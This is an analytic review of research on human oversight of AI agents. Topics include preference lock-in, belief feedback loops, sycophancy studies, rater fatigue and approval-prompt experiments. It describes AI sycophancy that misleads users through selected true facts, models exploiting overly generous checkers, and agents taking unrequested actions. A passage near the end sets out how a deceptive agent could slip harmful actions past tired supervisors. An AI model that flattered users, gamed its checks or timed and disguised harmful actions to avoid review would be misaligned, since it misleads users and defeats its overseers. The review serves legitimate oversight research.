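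More recent work mostly accepts the problem and tries to determine which changes should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, so it should be governed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of mind from changes that designers might want to ignore, and suggests giving priority to judgements people made after weighing all the information in front of them. By that standard, an agent should not infer new preferences from a programmer who has stopped reading the requests. Current methods rarely draw such distinctions. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), they still aim at a fixed set of values or at whatever the user currently seems to prefer.

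### When beliefs travel in a circle

Bob's system changed him because doing so raised its score. People and AI systems can also mislead each other when neither has anything to gain. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown number. At every step, each member takes a new measurement with some random error. The users report their overall estimates and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and broadcasts the result, and each user combines the broadcast with their own measurements.

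Two weights describe how much the AI and its users trust each other. The AI weights each user's reported confidence by λ1, and each user weights the AI's by λ2. A weight of 1 means taking the reported confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating the estimate as a tenth as precise as reported.

A user double counts evidence by adding the broadcast to their own measurements as if it were independent, when part of it is what that user reported earlier. The user then reports their inflated confidence to the AI, which broadcasts it to everyone, and they all count it again.

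Each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ1λ2. If this product is below 1, the echo fades. If it is above 1, the echo grows until it drowns out new measurements. Qiu and colleagues proved that beliefs reach the truth with probability 1 when the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 when it is greater. (The theorem as printed refers to each member's private estimate, which always approaches the truth because it is just an average of that member's own measurements. The proof makes sense only for the combined estimate.)

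For example, a group of 101 members has 100 users. With both weights at 0.10, the product is 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1. Old evidence continues to count as much as it did at first, but new measurements keep arriving, so the group still finds the truth, though it is overconfident along the way. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. An early measurement then counts almost 7 times as much after ten round trips as it did at first, and about 117 times as much after 25. The group settles on a value that depends on its early errors and becomes increasingly certain of that value.

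That value is false in that it isn't exactly right, and the theorem leaves open how far off it is. The early errors of 100 people partly cancel out, so the group may end up close to the truth. The greater concern is that further evidence can no longer change the group's estimate. The model also assumes everyone's errors are independent. If the users start with a shared misconception, averaging won't remove it.

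Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a relatively weak condition, since each side can discount the other's confidence almost tenfold and still exceed it. Whether it is weak depends on how the AI's trust in each user changes with the size of the group. They partly acknowledge this, noting that people discount each voice more in a large crowd. If the AI averages its users, their weights add up to 1, so λ1 is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ2. Beliefs then lock in only if users trust the AI's estimate more than their own. Some users may well do that, but it is a much stronger condition than a weight of 0.11.

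They also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents played the users and another copy of the same model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played an authority they consulted. Each agent held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority read all the opinions and broadcast a combined view, and the agents revised their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, opinions started in two camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds.

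This shows the loop can occur in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the agents were following instructions to trust an authority, and they received no new facts that contradicted it. How often they fell back on hedged opinions also depended on which language model the researchers used, so some of the convergence may come from the model's tendencies rather than from the loop.

Real users can check facts, and real AI systems learn partly from sources other than their users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues say both work against lock-in but leave open how strongly. In their model, users also never talk to each other. They found mixed evidence of the feedback loop in real chat logs, and they cite laboratory experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which people and AI amplified each other's biases.

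Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion with a different model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Each person gets one piece of evidence at the start, then learns only from other people and from an AI that trains on everyone's current beliefs. The group always ends up agreeing, and the paper examines whether the consensus gives each person's evidence the right weight. People belong to a majority or a minority and listen mostly to their own group, so majority views get too much weight even before the AI is introduced.

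In this model, whether the AI helps depends on how fast it updates. If it updates too quickly, practically no way of weighting the training data improves reliably, across a range of plausible societies, on having no AI, because the AI trains on beliefs it has just shaped and feeds them back. Some weightings do reliably help if the AI updates slowly enough.

When a majority group is twice the size of a minority and both rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight makes learning worse, however mixed or segregated the society is. Giving extra weight to the minority helps only at moderate levels of segregation. Using a separate AI for each topic, trained on people who know that topic, improves learning on every topic compared with having no AI, because errors about one topic don't spread to the others. This suggests that an approver's judgement is more useful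 to a developer when the approver knows the task and the developer doesn't retrain on that judgement immediately.

### One person and an agreeable chatbot

Approval usually involves one person reading what one system has written. Several formal models from 2026 describe this situation, prompted by reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations. The suspected cause is sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with its user.

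*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The user starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question. In each round, the user voices an opinion, chosen with probability proportional to their current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing a fact if necessary. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

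An impartial chatbot misled almost no users. A chatbot that was sycophantic in every response misled half of them, because the first opinion a user voiced decided the outcome. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one response out of ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which true fact to mention. If the user voices the wrong opinion, there is a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it. An impartial chatbot would mention a supporting fact only 40% of the time. The user therefore hears true facts that mostly support the wrong answer, and becomes more confident in it.

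Warning users also reduced the number of false certainties at every level of sycophancy, because warned users try to work out how sycophantic the chatbot is and discount what it tells them. But false certainties remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of responses were sycophantic. Above 50%, users noticed the flattery and false certainties became less common. Warned users were worse off with a truthful sycophant than with one that made things up, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery. An agent that seeks approval can therefore mislead people without lying, even when they know about the risk.

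Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a similar result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and tested it on people. If a chatbot produces examples that fit the user's current guess and the user takes them for a fair sample, the user becomes more confident in that guess. Across many such users, the average belief in each possible answer does not change, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

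In the test, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further sequences. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Among those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without special instructions. Confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale in the random group and rose by 5 points among those using the ordinary chatbot.

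The task took about five minutes and the stakes were low, so the experiment can't show the effects of months of use. It also measured influence in only one direction, since the chatbot didn't learn from the participants. But it supports the model on the point that matters for oversight, because people became more confident in a wrong answer even though nobody told them anything false.

It is less clear whether training on approval causes sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that language models kept deferring to users' false claims even when no approval was at stake. The models also revised their answers in response to other sources, and the internal components that support deference to users also matter for this useful updating. Removing all approval-seeking might therefore still leave a model that gives its user's claims too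 much weight, and suppressing that tendency could make the model worse at accepting corrections.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) distinguishes four pathways of influence: from the person to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the person, and from each side's earlier messages to its own later ones. Correcting only the chatbot would leave the influence of the person's own earlier messages in place. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a more optimistic model, in which a belief can settle into either a true or a delusional state, and sufficiently strong and genuine outside evidence can move a person back to the true one. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that such accounts focus mainly on what people believe. Chandra and colleagues themselves note that real cases also involve people spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from their friends.

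### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply similar reasoning to people who supervise agents, though without a mathematical model. They argue that supervising an agent for a long time makes people tired and out of touch with the work, so they approve more quickly and accept explanations that merely read well. If the developer treats approvals as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful judgement even harder, so the next round of approvals is worse. This can happen without anyone intending it if approvals no longer measure what the developer wanted them to measure.

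In the worked example from the off-switch games, 70% of the agent's actions are good (+10) and 30% are bad (−20), and the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of the good ones. If the reviewer catches half of the bad actions when the agent describes its work plainly, but only 14% when it writes a smooth summary, then the smooth summary raises the approval rate and lowers the total value of the approved actions.

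| | Plain description | Smooth summary |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of requests approved | 83% | 94% |
| Average value to the person | 3.79 | 1.63 |

The proposed actions are the same in both columns. Training on approvals would still favour the smooth summary, even though that summary more than halves the value to the person. The two catch rates are assumptions, and the size of the effect depends entirely on how much a summary can lower the catch rate.

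Mitchell and colleagues are right to call their loop "potential", because researchers have measured some of its links separately but not the loop as a whole. There is evidence that supervisors take shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. There is also evidence that people like output that weakens their judgement. Users in one cited study preferred more sycophantic models, and users in another gave good ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

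The experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* showed that human feedback can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) is the closest test of how a tired judge would affect a model in training, though it used software in place of people. It trained copies of one model against automatic checkers that the researchers had deliberately degraded in different ways, while an exact checker kept the true score. Models exploited a checker when it was too generous about something they could do, and the degraded checker's own scores did not reveal this. An outdated checker that marked too harshly did little damage. In two runs it scored the model's training work about 0.31 and 0.38 too low, yet on separate tests marked by the exact checker, the model still improved from 0.73 to 0.88 and 0.84 respectively. A tired approver errs on the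 generous side, which is the kind of error that models exploited.

The link between a particular person's fatigue and a later model's behaviour has not been established. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the strain of rating work could bias the reward models that developers build from people's ratings, but acknowledges that the size of any effect on model behaviour is unknown. Developers usually check a reward model against further ratings from the same group of people, so if everyone in the group is under strain, the check would miss the bias and the model would appear to agree with human judgement. Replacing people with AI judges might not help, because a judge that had picked up the bias could pass it on to the models it rates.

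Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects on people are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. The two tasks do differ, but the evidence they offer for lasting harm is thin. It consists largely of self-reports of lost concentration and a study of brain activity during essay writing, and neither follows supervisors of agents over months.

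Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and some of their own remedies are tools of this kind. But an explanation helps only if the person reads it carefully, which a tired supervisor has stopped doing. Explanations can also be wrong, or can lead the person to settle on the agent's answer before forming their own.

The last objection is that alignment will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that preference training can't be relied on to produce systems aligned enough to go unsupervised if raters reward whatever is fluent and agreeable. This is their strongest reply because it doesn't depend on fatigue and applies to anyone whose approval the system can win without doing the job well. They conclude that preference training can be part of oversight only if developers check approvals against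 an independent measure of quality.

The mathematical models support the idea that a person inside the training loop corrects the system only as long as their judgement stays partly independent of it. Bob's approval after his conversion is no evidence that converting him was right, and a user's agreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI is right if the user is repeating what it broadcast. Complete independence isn't necessary. In Qiu and colleagues' model, if the AI gives each of 100 users a weight of 0.11, the users only have to lower their trust in it from 0.11 to 0.09 to reach the truth again, because that brings the product (100 × 0.11 × 0.09) down to 0.99.

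The reviewer has to know something relevant that didn't come from the agent, for example by having looked at the shared server before reading why the agent wants to delete a branch from it. Independence alone is not enough, since the coin-tossing reviewer in the off-switch games was entirely independent of the agent and made things worse.

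## Experiments on whether people catch an agent's harmful actions

The formal models treat the catch rate as an input. Experimenters measure it by having people supervise a system, making it go wrong at known moments, and counting how often they stop it. A low count can mean people didn't notice the harmful action, or they noticed it and let it through. Sending fewer requests might help people who aren't paying attention, but it won't help people who read a harmful request and think it is fine.

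### Students flying with an unreliable aid

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, in 1999. Aviation Today (2000) covered it as a warning about modern cockpits, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They steered with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges for events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments never were.

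The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students flying without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, each of which the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and almost a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students who didn't. But a student who always followed the aid would have got 88 right, so the students' supervision added less than one correct response. They responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events the aid got wrong, but incorrectly to about five of the events it got right.

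These students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Psychologists call this drop in attention "complacency". In a follow-up experiment, having a second student share the monitoring made no detectable difference.

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the computer instead. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined that they were pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. Choices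 were scored +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly followed whichever source was said to be more reliable. The average was again close to zero when 69 other students had to decide whether to stop an overheating car.

Skitka concluded that people in the flight experiments had probably failed to check the instruments, rather than checked and discounted them. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The written scenario gave students both readings and didn't require them to steer at the same time. It shows that people can weigh a gauge fairly against a computer once they have seen both, but not how often a busy person would check the gauge.

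Supervisors may also have to take over when the automation fails. In an experiment with an expert system that handled a navigation task, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to make decisions after the system failed. The amount of control they had kept while the system was working strongly affected how much they lost track of the situation.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

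In August 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger experiment on approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew it only as a coding study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the study software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved the command.

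The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
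| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either safeguard could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That rate is 76 percentage points higher than the testers' alone and 0.6 points higher than auto mode's alone.

The testers also tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, which reduced the protection they added. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If the two safeguards had failed independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, instead of 6. Some of those commands may have looked less dangerous than the others.

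Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. In the worked example from the off-switch games, the testers' decline would reduce the value of the veto from 0.81 to 0.09 if the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of good actions.

Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but part of it may instead reflect differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

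The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the company's real users approve 97% of permission prompts, so 13.6% could also be too high. The experiment can't show which bias is stronger.

More importantly, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in the experiment. The catch rates alone therefore don't show which arrangement is better overall, though the difference between them is large enough that the testers are unlikely to have been the better safeguard.

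The study provides little evidence about agents that actively try to do harm. The study software, rather than the agent, inserted the dangerous command, so the agent had no reason to prepare the tester for it or explain it away. A command that doesn't belong to the task may also be unusually easy for auto mode to catch, because auto mode compares commands with what the user asked for. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. The company's commercial interest in the result is another reason for caution. The 13.6% figure is probably a fair estimate for people clicking through requests on somebody else's project, but less reliable for other situations.

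Programmers also supervise agents in ways other than answering approval prompts. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, oversight starts when they configure an agent and plan its work, and continues as they verify the results. A developer who clicks through prompts might still reject a bad plan beforehand or find the damage afterwards.

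### Unrequested actions that people approve

People supervising a shorter, plainer sequence of actions did much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what anyone had asked for. Every request described the action in ordinary language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

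In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. They had only 18 requests to consider, more than a third of them for actions nobody had asked for, and they didn't have to interpret any code.

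The approvals varied widely from one action to another.

| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about every action | Approved when asked under one's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
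| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

People who approved requests without reading them would approve all of these at about the same rate. Approval rates ranged from 21% to 88%, which suggests that most people read the requests, and that many noticed the extra action and agreed to it. Inattention probably contributed less to these approvals than to those in the coding study.

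Not all of these approvals were clearly failures. Yan counts the phone call as overreach because the task didn't call for it, but the user answering the prompt is entitled to accept an extra service. The group blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions. The deletion is harder to excuse, since a third of the group let the assistant permanently delete a work record they hadn't asked it to delete.

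Yan also tested whether people catch more when a model handles the routine approval requests. For 44 participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions in advance and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven that nobody had asked for. These participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that nobody had asked for, no better than the group that answered all 18 requests. This differs from Tong's model of the warehouse robot, which suggests that rarer requests should be better warnings. A request may not work as a warning unless people know why they are receiving it.

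Another 35 people wrote rules beforehand for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered every request.

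The people who chose "never" weren't asked, so those percentages describe somewhat different sets of people. But even with the automatic refusals included, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the rules group. After statistical adjustment, its catch rate was 20 percentage points lower than the rate in the group that answered every request (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). Yan recruited some extra people for the rules group alone, so assignment wasn't fully random. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions. People in the rules group reported about as much control as the other groups but stopped fewer unrequested actions.

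### Reading a request without seeing the danger

Sometimes a person reads an approval request carefully and still can't judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes approval prompts that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Being more alert won't help much unless the person reads the script, which takes time the agent was supposed to save.

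The agent's own description of its work can mislead in a similar way. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The interface showed the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The participants supervised three tasks at once, because people want to do other work while they wait for slow agents.

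Participants working with the agent failed one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items in the shopping cart. The participant was paying attention, but read and believed the log instead of checking the cart, which held only two. In most of the failed appetizer searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

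Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. The sample is too small for exact estimates, but the rise in confidence is worrying because people who feel sure have little reason to check again. Across the project, people who accepted wrong answers often justified them by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

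People can also stop a harmful action without understanding what is wrong with it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are website designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Participants did some tasks by hand and supervised others by watching recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

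People avoided ten kinds of manipulation more often when supervising an agent than when doing the task by hand, and two kinds less often. Everyone avoided the other four either way. People avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time when supervising, compared with 33% by hand. But they reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% by hand. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided the manipulation without noticing it.

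This kind of caution raises the catch rate, but people also abandon more tasks. Tang and colleagues counted stopping as a way of avoiding manipulation, so these results don't show how many people both avoided it and got what they wanted. The study also compared people using an agent with people working alone, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a human supervisor to an agent. Each percentage seems to be based on about a dozen people, so the results for individual designs could easily change in a larger study.

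The interviews suggest why awareness fell. Eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and its on-screen actions and often missing changes, and 13 said they had to guess why it made its choices. Others looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants almost always examined the agent's work when it asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. People may take an agent's requests seriously when it makes few of them, although Yan's results show that they may still approve what they have read.

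### Checking a system that is usually right

People who check an agent's work after it is finished, rather than approving actions as they happen, can take their time. *HANSEL* (2026) tested how well people check answers that web agents had already produced. Without special tools, people submitted the right answer in 89.3% of trials when the agent was right and 60.7% when it was wrong. With a tool that displayed the agent's supporting evidence, the figures were 96.4% and 67.9%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

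Checking a system's answer is harder when the reviewer doesn't know the subject. The check then depends on what questions the reviewer thinks to ask, and seeing the answer first can influence those questions. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined how this tendency might affect people who know that a model is usually but not always right.

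In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers picked the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants guessed first, then questioned the model and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question and had advice on how to cross-examine the model.

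Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally answered wrong. People got 72 of these right, a catch rate of 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues then read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer. Another 12 successes came from things like slips, outside help or knowledge that the person already had. Only 40 people had caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, so effective questioning caught about 21% of the errors.

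The overall accuracy of 71% implies that people were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly. Compared with always deferring to the model, they lost about 13 percentage points by rejecting correct answers and gained about 9 by rejecting wrong ones. A person can therefore question the model in good faith and still do worse than someone who defers to it. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall.

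In the second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. After researching the answers, they were more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Batista and Griffiths found something similar when a chatbot supplied examples that fitted people's guesses, but participants in this experiment could look for evidence wherever they liked.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants were significantly less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond a single exchange. People working with the model may have done better partly because they answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

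That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and the models in these experiments are far weaker than current ones. The advantage may last longer for judging agents' requests than for answering factual questions, because knowing what the team needs helps a programmer judge a request to delete an old branch. That knowledge helps much less with a request to change an encryption algorithm that only the agent understands.

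### Honest errors and planted misbehaviour

Most of these studies tested whether people catch unintentional errors. The experimenters programmed the flight simulator's aid to fail in certain ways, but it had no aim of its own. The browser agent studied by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and the models in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues made real mistakes. In the dark-pattern study, the websites were deceptive, while the agent tried to finish its task.

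In the two studies closest to misalignment, researchers planted the bad behaviour. Anthropic inserted a command that no well-behaved agent would issue in that situation, and Yan scripted an assistant to do more than it was asked. Neither study tested an agent that was pursuing its own goal or trying to win approval. Yan's assistant also described its unrequested actions accurately, which a deceptive agent would have little reason to do.

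An agent could exploit the weaknesses these experiments exposed to get a harmful action approved. It could wait until the person had answered 50 harmless requests, when the testers' catch rate was about 5%, or hide the damage in a script with an ordinary name. It could also present the action as a small favour, like the phone call to the airport that nearly nine in ten people approved. Earlier research on AI advisers found that people and other judges agree more often with stronger advisers, including when those advisers argue for a wrong answer.

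Catch rates would therefore probably be lower than in these experiments if the agent were trying to deceive its supervisor, at least when the supervisor works under similar conditions.

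## Experiments on how well people and AI perform together

Researchers have tested how well people and AI do a job together far more often than whether people stop harmful actions. The results matter for oversight because organisations will find it hard to keep a person in the loop who makes the work worse. But most of these experiments used AI that made unintentional mistakes, and average accuracy is a poor guide to rare, serious harm.

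### Augmentation, synergy and effect sizes

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice produced augmentation, because people did better with it than without it, but not synergy, because the AI did better still on its own. When the same experimenters switched to photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which counts as synergy because the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone.

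Experiments measure performance in different units, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale such as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a *g* of 0.5 means a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about 64% of the time.

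A *g* calculated from accuracy does not reflect how serious each error is. A system that makes one disastrous error in a thousand tasks can have the same *g* as a system whose errors are all trivial.

### What two large reviews found

The 2024 review pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

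People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. In the hotel-review task, people alone did little better than guessing, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

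If this pattern holds, giving people the final say will lower average performance on more and more tasks as AI overtakes people at them. Results were better for creating things, such as text or images, than for choosing among fixed options. The average effect for creative tasks was positive (*g* = 0.19), but the true effect could be zero, and only about a tenth of the effect sizes came from these tasks.

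Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of these experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, with an almost entirely new set of studies.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451, in 420 papers |
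| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not good evidence that people and AI are getting worse at working together. Without eight outlying experiments, the newer figure would be −0.20. Only about one experiment in eight tested the AI alone, and without that comparison an experiment can show that AI helps people but not that people help the AI.

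In both reviews, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. In the update, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, whether measured against people alone (p = 0.005) or against the better of people alone and AI alone (p = 0.031). The reviewers tested many characteristics separately without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens the second result. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had divided the work in advance, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance.

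Dividing the work between a person and an agent may improve performance but weaken oversight. If the person writes the specification and the agent writes the code, the agent is autonomous in writing the code unless someone adds a step to check it.

AI agents also did most of the reviewing for the update. They found 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and accepted 420 papers after looking for the full texts. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company re-examine samples of 30. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring, but the samples are small, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. The review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which probably leaves out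 most experiments on the newest agents.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 clinicians' judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better on average than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. A hospital that only compared clinicians with and without AI would conclude that the partnership works, without seeing that the AI did better alone.

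People sometimes perform better than AI, and help from an AI that performs better than they do doesn't always improve their results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment in some cases but not in others. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, although the judge agreed with its recommendations somewhat more often (about 76% of the time, compared with 70% without it). Following the recommendations automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

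### Learning when to trust the AI

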